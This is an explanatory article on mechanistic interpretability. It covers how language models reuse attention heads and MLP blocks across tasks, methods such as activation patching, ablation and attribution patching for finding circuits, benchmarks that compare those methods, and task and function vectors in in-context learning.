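# Mechanistic interpretability of how language models perform several tasks at once

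## What does it mean for a language model to perform several tasks?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. One run of the network is called a forward pass. To produce a longer answer, a program repeatedly appends a token to the text and runs the network again. Every run uses the same weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers that training has fixed. With these weights, one model can translate a sentence, add two numbers, recall a capital city and follow an instruction.

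Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain such abilities from the computations inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as the study of a model's parameters and activations (the numbers the network computes on a given input) in relation to its behaviour. A natural question about a model with many abilities is how they fit into one network. Papers on the subject use "several tasks" for three different situations, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to another.

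### Three meanings of "several tasks"

In the simplest case, a model uses the same weights to perform different tasks on different prompts. For example, a competent model favours "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and it should continue "91 + 83 =" with "174". Each prompt involves only one task, and the question is what the two runs have in common. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, study this case with six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice questions, and compare the parts of the model that matter for each task.

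A model can also work on several tasks in a single forward pass. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) studied this using in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. They mixed examples of different tasks and ended the prompt with a query to which all the tasks could apply. A shortened prompt in their style is "11 + 26 → 37, 30 + 12 → quarante-deux, 91 + 83 →". Both "174" and "cent soixante-quatorze" are correct. In each of the four mixtures they tried, the models gave appreciable probability to the right answers of at least two tasks, which they called task superposition. The finished text still contains one answer, because the program that runs the model picks one token at a time. A forward pass gives probabilities only for the next token, so it covers only the first token of the French answer.

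A single task can also consist of subtasks that must run together. The prompt "Translate from English to French: The bridge is closed." calls for one output, which must be in French and have the same meaning as the English sentence. A fluent French sentence about the weather fails, and so does an English paraphrase.

*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze et al., 2026) looked for this division inside several open models. The prompts held five sample translations and a new sentence to translate, and the researchers spoiled the samples in two ways. In some prompts, they used correct translations into assorted other languages, which kept the meaning but removed the cue to the target language. In others, they used random sentences in the target language, which kept that cue but removed the meaning. They then measured which attention heads, the units that copy information from one position in the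 text to another, could restore the right next token when given their activity from unspoiled prompts. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning had a Jaccard index of 0.13, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

Disabling the two groups also had different effects. When the researchers disabled 1% of the heads, all of them language heads, the model could no longer keep to the target language when translating out of English and switched languages mid-sentence. When they disabled meaning heads instead, it repeated the source sentence or translated badly. In translations into English, it still produced English whichever group they disabled, probably because English is its default from training. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar split, with some heads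 attending mainly to the source words and others to markers such as the name of a language or a colon.

I would not read this as a complete list of translation's subtasks, because two kinds of spoiled prompt can reveal only two kinds of head. Earlier work had identified heads that match each output word to its source word, but these heads did not appear in either group. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to a difference in what their method and the earlier one test for.

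### Inside a forward pass

The sentence about Mary and John is a convenient example because *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced it in detail through GPT-2 small. This early OpenAI model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Today's language models use the same basic design, the transformer.

The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer consists of a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block.

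An attention head computes three short vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the results into attention weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. In the Mary sentence, a few heads in the late layers, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, copy the correct name into the stream at the final "to". From that position, they direct 0.59 of their attention to the name on average.

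An MLP block, by contrast, transforms the vector at each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $h$ is the stream at one position. The matrix $W_1$ expands it into a longer list of numbers, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ transforms each number separately (a common choice sets negative ones to zero), and $W_2$ brings the list back to the size of the stream. The terms $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and its value after $\sigma$ is the neuron's activation. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes each neuron as responding to one direction in the stream and adding back one vector in proportion to its activation. Some recent models, such as DeepSeek-V3, instead use a "mixture of experts", which consists of many smaller parallel MLPs and sends each token through only a few of them.

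After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Over 100,000 sentences of the Mary type, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. Whether a model "performs" a task therefore depends partly on whether we measure how it ranks the answers or how much probability it gives the right one.

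### Why one part can serve many tasks

Heads and MLP blocks add to the stream and never overwrite it. Barez and colleagues write out what follows, leaving aside a rescaling step (layer normalisation):

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

The residual stream after layer $\ell$ is the sum of the initial embedding $h_0$ and everything the attention heads and MLP blocks have added so far. A vector that a head adds in layer 2 is still in the sum at layer 11, where any head or MLP block can read it, unless something in between has added its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting links "virtual weights". If an earlier part writes through the matrix $W_O^1$ and a later part reads through $W_I^2$, the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ acts as a direct connection between them, however many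 layers lie between. When this product is near zero, the later part reads almost nothing of what the earlier one wrote.

Tasks can share a part of a model when the part does the same thing regardless of how later layers use its output. For example, an attention head that copies a name to the end of a sentence does so whether a later layer uses the name to complete a story or to look up a birthplace. Training can add a new use for an existing part without changing the part.

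Components that write to the same residual stream can overlap, but they don't have to. An attention head writes to a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces. Overlap becomes harder to avoid as more components write to the stream. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have written to the stream is a hundred times its number of dimensions.

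An MLP block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus a constant. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore treats attention heads and single neurons as the same kind of unit, each adding its own contribution. Researchers can choose how finely to divide the model before they look for the parts a task needs.

### Circuits, polysemantic neurons and two kinds of superposition

A circuit is a small subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. For the Mary sentence, Wang and colleagues propose a circuit containing 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads.

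How small this set of heads is depends on how it is counted. The researchers give its size as 1.1% because they count each head separately at each token position, but it contains 18% of the model's heads. The heads also do not perform the task alone, since the model could not perform it when the researchers removed all the MLP blocks after the first.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affects the model's behaviour with respect to each of these things.

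A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, typically as a direction in its activations. In feature superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), their directions are almost perpendicular, so each active feature also produces a weak signal along several others, but this interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

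Neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an exercise in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activation. Some of the other neurons may have a single meaning that GPT-4 missed, so the figure is only a rough guide to how common polysemantic neurons are. It is even weaker evidence for feature superposition, which is one possible explanation for such neurons but not the only one. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons, and they call superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

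Task superposition shares a word with feature superposition and little else. It is a fact about the output: one distribution over next tokens contains the correct answers to more than one task. Xiong and colleagues offer a simple model of it:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\,P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

If a prompt makes "add, answer in digits" 60% likely and "add, answer in French" 40% likely, and the model puts all its probability on one answer for each task, the digits get a probability of 60% and the French words 40%. This formula weights each task's answer by the task's probability. Xiong and colleagues call it an over-simplification, and it is compatible with any mechanism that produces these probabilities.

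Either phenomenon can occur without the other. A network whose features overlap heavily may still put 99% of its probability on one answer. Xiong and colleagues prove that a transformer can perform task superposition by building one by hand in which different attention heads carry out the different tasks, so blending tasks in the output does not require overlapping features.

### Separate machinery, general machinery or a mixture

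If each task had its own components, removing the ones used for addition would disrupt addition without affecting translation, and the circuits for unrelated tasks would share few components. This arrangement would make it easiest to inspect or disable a single ability.

Alternatively, the model might use the same general machinery for every task, with a signal that controls what it does. The same attention heads and MLP blocks would retrieve, copy and combine information on every prompt, while a vector in the residual stream would indicate the current task. Circuits for different tasks would then largely overlap, and transplanting the signal from one prompt to another should change what the model does. Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour reusable operations, in which case heavy overlap between circuits would be a real property of the model rather than a flaw in the method used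 to find them.

Their own measurements fit a mixture that depends on the size of the components examined. They divided five models in two ways, into attention heads and whole MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model) and into single neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). The circuits of heads and blocks had much in common even for unrelated tasks, while the circuits of neurons overlapped only for closely related tasks. Both results can hold because a block contains thousands of neurons, and two tasks that use entirely different neurons within it will both fail if the whole block is removed.

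Whether tasks appear to share machinery also depends on how finely one divides them. Lasnier and colleagues tested 20 translation directions, from English into ten languages and back, and found that largely the same heads were used in all of them. This experiment suggests that tasks share their machinery if English-to-French and English-to-Hindi count as two tasks, but that they mostly do not if the two tasks are choosing the language and keeping the meaning.

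## How do researchers find the parts of a model that a task depends on?

Every attention head and neuron computes something on every prompt, whether or not the task needs it. To find the parts a task depends on, researchers change what one part contributes during the forward pass and measure how the model's answer changes. They used experiments of this kind to find that 20 translation directions use largely the same heads.

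### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two prompts differ in one chosen respect. For example, the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John".

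The experiment also needs a score, commonly the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the value the model gives a token before the softmax function. A difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John" (since $e^3 \approx 20$), and a negative difference means "John" is more probable. For GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 on clean sentences of this type.

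The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, note the logit difference and save the activation of one part, such as the output of one attention head at the final "to".
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and note the logit difference again.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite that head's output with the saved one. All later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream.
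4. Compare the three logit differences.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 1 after patching. The share of the effect that the patch restores is

$$\frac{1-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

One activation from one head restored half of the difference between the two prompts. Researchers repeat this for every head or MLP block and average the results over many pairs of prompts.

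Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer. The parts' contributions to the logit difference roughly add up, as they do in the residual stream. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also filters out parts that only favour names in general, because these raise both logits. However, a patch that wrecked the computation and left the two names equally likely would move the score from −1 to 0, which the formula above would count as restoring a quarter of the effect. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

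The result depends on the corrupted prompt, because patching can only find parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. The table adapts some of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples to the sentence about Mary and John.

| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John … Mary gave" | the right name and its position | parts that carry the name or its position |
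| "John and Mary … Mary gave" | the right name, which still comes first | parts that carry the name itself |
| "Mary and John … Sally gave" | no name occurs twice | parts that respond to the repetition |
| "Anna and Tom … Peter gave" | all the names | as many of the relevant parts as possible |

To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", researchers can replace some of the model's activations with those from another sentence, which is called patching. Patching from the Italian version would locate the parts that track the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" would locate the parts that deal with the landmark and retrieve its city. Two studies that patch from different sentences can therefore report different parts without contradicting each other.

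### Restoring an answer and breaking one

The example above copied a clean activation into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, researchers copy a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Noising and denoising can give different results for the same part of a model, so a search that uses only one of them can miss important heads. Suppose a late head produces the right name only when two earlier heads both send it information. Denoising just one of the earlier heads doesn't restore the answer, because the other still carries corrupted information, but noising either one breaks the answer. If either earlier head is enough by itself, denoising one restores the answer, and noising one does no damage because the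 other still works.

Wang and colleagues found redundancy in GPT-2 small. When they disabled all the name movers (the heads that copy the correct name) at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they call backup name movers, took over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which this kind of compensation offset about 70% of the loss. In such a case, disabling a part still has an effect, but one much smaller than the part's normal contribution.

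Denoising can also mislead because a late activation already contains the results of earlier layers. Copying the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer would restore the answer completely, but it would show only that the model had worked out the answer on the clean prompt, not where it did so. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to calling a successfully patched set of parts "the" mechanism of a behaviour. The patch shows that changing these parts is enough to shift the output, but changing other parts might shift it just as well, and the model might not need the patched ones.

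### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether a head acts on the output directly or through other heads. Path patching restricts the change to chosen connections. Wang and colleagues introduced a version in which the model processes the original sentence, but one head's output is replaced with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. The replacement affects its target only along routes that pass through no other attention head.

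The researchers used the method to trace the computation backwards from the output. The name movers had the largest direct effect on the correct name's advantage. The researchers then patched the paths into the name movers' queries, which determine where these heads attend, and found four heads that steer them away from the repeated name. Those four heads depended on earlier heads that detect repeated names. Together, the heads carry out a simple algorithm that collects the names in the sentence, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the one that remains.

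In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the analysis on the larger GPT-2 Medium. They found the same kinds of heads, with some differences in detail, so the algorithm is not unique to one trained network, although both models belong to the same family.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a part's contribution and needs no second prompt. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a collection of prompts.

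Zeroing a part's output can mislead researchers because the part may never output anything near zero. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt, later layers may depend on that vector, and zeroing the head could break the model even if the head carries no information about the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to mean ablation.

The mean has to come from suitable prompts, because averaging preserves what the prompts have in common and removes what varies between them. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that had the same grammar as the originals but each contained three different names. This kept the information that a name appears at a given position but removed the name's identity. If they had averaged over the original sentences, in which one name always occurs twice, the replacement would have kept information about the repetition,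 which the task depends on.

The choice between zero and mean ablation does not always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani compared six tasks using zero ablation, and their conclusions held when they repeated the comparison with mean ablation.

### Faster approximations

Exact patching takes a separate forward pass for each part on each prompt. This is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. But researchers often want to test edges, the connections through which one part's output reaches another part's input. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in the same model. Testing each of them on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take more than 32 million forward passes.

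Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It multiplies the difference between a part's two activations by a gradient:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (z' - z)\cdot \nabla S$$

Here $z$ is the activation on the clean prompt, $z'$ is the activation on the corrupted one, and $S$ is the score. The gradient $\nabla S$ measures how fast the score changes with each number in the activation. A single backward pass, the same procedure used in training, computes the gradients for every part of the model. Each pair of prompts therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many parts the model has.

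Attribution patching's estimate is accurate only if the score changes linearly between the two activations. In a hypothetical case, a head's activation is a single number, and the score rises one for one with the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. The activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the score by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

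Hanna and colleagues address this problem with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (z' - z)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla S\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted prompts after the network has converted their tokens into vectors, and $m$ is the number of blends, which Hanna and colleagues set to five. If the activation in the invented example changes linearly with the blend, it takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two values and 0 at the others, so it averages 0.4. Multiplying this average by the difference of −2 gives an estimated effect of −0.8, close to the true −1. This method requires about five times as much gradient computation as plain attribution patching.

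Relevance patching also uses a single backward pass, but it replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025, *RelP*). That technique passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing each part's share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. Special rules keep the total the same throughout. One treats the attention weights as constants, although they too depend on the input.

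Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two fast methods, attribution patching and RelP, with exact patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. For the outputs of the MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's scores had almost no correlation with the exact ones (0.006), while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. RelP also did better across the other models they tried, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG, another fast method, and RelP often select different parts for the same task.

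### Sufficiency and faithfulness

After ranking edges by these scores, researchers must decide how many to include in the circuit. According to *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), they usually average each edge's score over a dataset and keep the smallest set of top edges that reaches a target level of faithfulness, generally at least 80%. A different dataset for the same task can therefore yield a different circuit.

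A circuit is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. To test this, Hanna and colleagues run the model on clean prompts but feed corrupted activations through every edge outside the circuit. Faithfulness expresses the result on a scale:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{S(\text{circuit}) - S(\text{nothing})}{S(\text{full model}) - S(\text{nothing})}$$

$S(\text{nothing})$ is the score when every edge carries corrupted activations. In the invented example from before, the full model scores 3 and the fully corrupted model scores −1. A circuit that scores 2.6 has a faithfulness of 3.6/4, or 0.9. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

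Papers define faithfulness in different ways. Wang and colleagues measure it as the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the full model's. The model's logit difference was 3.56, and their circuit of 26 attention heads came within 0.46 of it, which they report as 87% of the model's performance.

A high score does not guarantee that the circuit contains everything the model uses. When Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads, it came even closer to the full model, with a gap of only 0.1. They therefore tested completeness by disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and comparing the two again. If the circuit is complete, this should impair both equally. The 26-head circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random, but a targeted search found combinations for which the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, so the model evidently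 can use components that the circuit lacks.

Some attention heads also make the right answer less likely. GPT-2 small has two that lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Leaving them out raises a circuit's score and can push its faithfulness above 1, even though the circuit then resembles the model less.

### Necessity and the random control

A circuit is necessary if the model fails at the task without it. Removing a tenth of a network's components will probably harm it whichever components they are, so the drop in accuracy has to exceed the general damage. For this comparison, Li and Subramani remove a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of attention heads and the same number of MLP blocks. They define

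$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, 70% after losing the random set and 25% after losing the circuit. Losing the circuit lowers accuracy by 65 points, but 20 of those reflect general damage, so the circuit's necessity is (70 − 25)/90 = 0.5. The random set should contain the same types of components as the circuit. Each MLP block has thousands of neurons, so a control consisting only of attention heads could make a circuit full of MLP blocks look more important to the task than it is.

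Merullo and colleagues used random heads as a control when they studied a task in which GPT-2 Medium had to name the colour of one of three objects in the prompt. They had identified a few heads that seemed to pass on information about which object the question concerned. When they prevented these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, roughly what choosing randomly among the three colours would give. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9% on average. This rules out the explanation that blocking any few heads in these layers would cause the drop.

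Researchers need to test for both sufficiency and necessity, because the model may have a backup for a sufficient circuit, and a necessary set of components may not perform the task by itself. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

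### Measuring the overlap of two circuits

To compare the circuits of two tasks, researchers can again use the Jaccard index, the shared parts as a fraction of all distinct parts:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits of 20 parts each share 15 parts, they have 25 distinct parts between them, and their Jaccard index is 15/25 = 0.6. This is lower than the percentage of parts each circuit shares with the other, which is 75%, so the two measures are not directly comparable.

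Chance alone produces some overlap. Two random sets that each contain 10% of a model's parts will on average share 1% of all parts and together cover 19%, which gives an index of about 0.05. For sets that each contain 30%, the index is about 0.18. These are rough baselines, because if a discovery method tends to select one kind of part, such as MLP blocks, two circuits will overlap more than random sets even if the tasks have nothing else in common.

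Overlap with a reference circuit is also a poor test of whether a discovery method works, because a circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still lack a few connections that the behaviour depends on. Hanna and colleagues compared plain edge attribution patching with EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Both methods found circuits that shared many components with reference circuits from exact interventions, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful on many of the tasks.

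### Which discovery methods work best?

Until recently, papers on discovery methods each used their own tasks and scores, which made the methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to standardise the comparison. Its tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and grade-school science questions from the ARC test. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Each prompt comes with fixed corrupted versions, because the contrast between the original and corrupted prompts largely defines the task.

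The benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher values mean that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a constant faithfulness of 1, so lower values are better and mean that the circuits behave more like the full model.

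EAP-IG with blended inputs performed best on average on both measures. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) later described a competition in which three teams entered eight methods on the same benchmark. The table gives some of the CMD scores from the two papers. A dash means that a method has no score.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 |
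|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (blended inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Filtering of unstable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |

All the methods beat random edges by a wide margin on GPT-2 small, but results on that model are weak grounds for choosing a method for other models. Exact patching was among the best methods on GPT-2 small but did badly on Qwen-2.5 and on a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit for indirect objects. When the methods were scored on how well they ranked that circuit's edges above the others, exact patching got 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores and 0.71 for EAP-IG.

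This is surprising, because the faster methods are approximations of exact patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few examples because it is slow. They also note that exact patching, like the approximations, tests each edge separately, and the effect of removing many edges together may differ from the sum of their individual effects. Close agreement with exact patching, as in the tests of RelP, is therefore good evidence that an approximation is accurate, but weaker evidence that it finds good circuits. Neither paper reports a score for RelP.

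Two ideas did well in the competition. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods. Another recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose effect kept switching between helpful and harmful. The second team's method also selected edges more carefully, but it did worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14 (lower is better).

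Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, because the best method depends on the measure. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the averaging method had the highest CPR, 2.43, which means that its circuits, on average across sizes, had more than twice the full model's faithfulness, defined as 1. Such circuits could help researchers find the parts that promote an answer, but they describe the model's normal behavior poorly. The competition did not compare how much compute the methods used, and the averaging method has scores only for the two smallest models.

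## How does a model represent which task it is to perform?

If a model uses the same attention heads and MLP blocks for many tasks, its activations must differ between a prompt that calls for a translation and one that calls for an antonym. In 2023, two research groups studying in-context learning used activation patching to look for that difference. Both found that they could transfer a task from one prompt to another by moving a single vector.

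### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model handles a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" in two stages. The earlier layers compress the examples into a vector at the final arrow, and the later layers apply the rule it encodes to "Corn". In symbols,

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\theta), \qquad \theta = A(S)$$

Here $T$ is the model, $S$ is the set of examples, and $x$ is the query to be answered. $A$ stands for the earlier layers, which turn the examples into the vector $\theta$, and $f$ stands for the later layers.

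In an ordinary forward pass, every layer can attend to both the examples and the query, so the two stages might not be separate at all. The researchers separated them in three steps:

1. Run the model on the examples followed by an unrelated query, such as "Plum", and save the residual stream at the final arrow after a chosen layer. This vector cannot contain the answer for corn.
2. Run the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrite the residual stream at the arrow, after the same layer, with the saved vector.
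3. Let the remaining layers finish. They have access to the query and the vector but not to the examples.

Hendel and colleagues call the saved vector a task vector. They tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven open models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, using the layer that worked best on separate data. With the vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt, while they reached only 10–20% with neither examples nor vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if it brings the model close to its accuracy with examples and above its accuracy without them.

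In another test, Hendel and colleagues left examples of one task in the prompt and injected the vector of another. The model could still attend to the examples, but it mostly performed the vector's task. When the examples changed verbs to the past tense and the vector came from prompts that changed them to the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples gave the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from prompts that capitalized a letter, the model gave the capital letter 77% of the time.

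The researchers also applied the model's final matrix to the vectors, as if they were the last layer's output, to see which tokens scored highest. For French-to-English translation, the top ten included "English", which had not appeared in the prompt, but also "Mason" and "gram", so these lists describe the task only loosely.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, wanted to know which attention heads carry the task to the end of the prompt. They first tried something simpler and averaged the whole residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts. When they added this average to the residual stream of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time with no examples in the prompt. Hoping for a stronger effect, they then looked for the heads responsible.

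For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over prompts for a task that the model answered correctly. They also prepared prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer followed a rule. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose:

$$\text{CIE}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

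In this formula, $a$ is the head's output, $\bar a^{\,t}$ is its average for task $t$, $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $y$ is the right answer. CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If the replacement raises the answer's probability from 10% to 14%, the CIE is 0.04. The researchers ranked the heads by their average indirect effect, which is the CIE averaged over prompts and tasks.

In GPT-J, they kept the top 10 of 448 heads. These heads lie mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the examples. The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs:

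$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads. A task vector overwrites the residual stream, but Todd and colleagues add the function vector to it, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
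|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly after ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector restores. On 34 further tasks without examples, the vectors gave 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2. They also worked in ordinary prose. The antonym vector raised the share of antonyms in GPT-J's continuations of 'The word "x", means' from 1.5% to 55.2%.

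These experiments are good evidence that a compact task signal exists and affects what the model does. They also show that the signal is only part of the mechanism. The antonym vector is the same for every query, so other parts of the model must work out that the opposite of "salty" is "sweet". Adding the vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it must be added before the layers that do this work. Todd and colleagues compare the vector to a function reference in a computer program, which identifies a procedure without carrying it out.

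Patching every head separately is slow. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) instead choose heads by how far their output departs from what their average attention would predict (*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*). This needs only one forward pass, and the resulting vectors transfer tasks about as accurately as those from patching.

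### How the examples add up

Todd and colleagues averaged each vector over many prompts, which left open how a model builds one from the few examples in front of it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, computed a separate function vector for each prompt, mainly in Google's Gemma-2-2B. To isolate one example's contribution, they blocked attention so that the last position could attend only to that example and the query. They then tried to rebuild the full vector as a weighted sum:

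$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the contribution of the $i$-th example, and $w_i$ is a weight for that position, fitted across a batch of prompts. The rebuilt vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the real ones (mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925). They explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average, and injecting them recovered most of the real vectors' effect on accuracy.

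This result follows partly from how attention works. A head's output is a sum of values weighted by attention, so if the weights and values were fixed, it would split exactly into one term per example. In a real prompt, the weights depend on the content, and later examples can take in information from earlier ones. The good fit shows that the sum still approximately holds despite these interactions, but not that each example contributes independently, because $v_i$ may already contain information from earlier examples. The sum also fitted well when the researchers blocked attention between examples, although the best weights were different.

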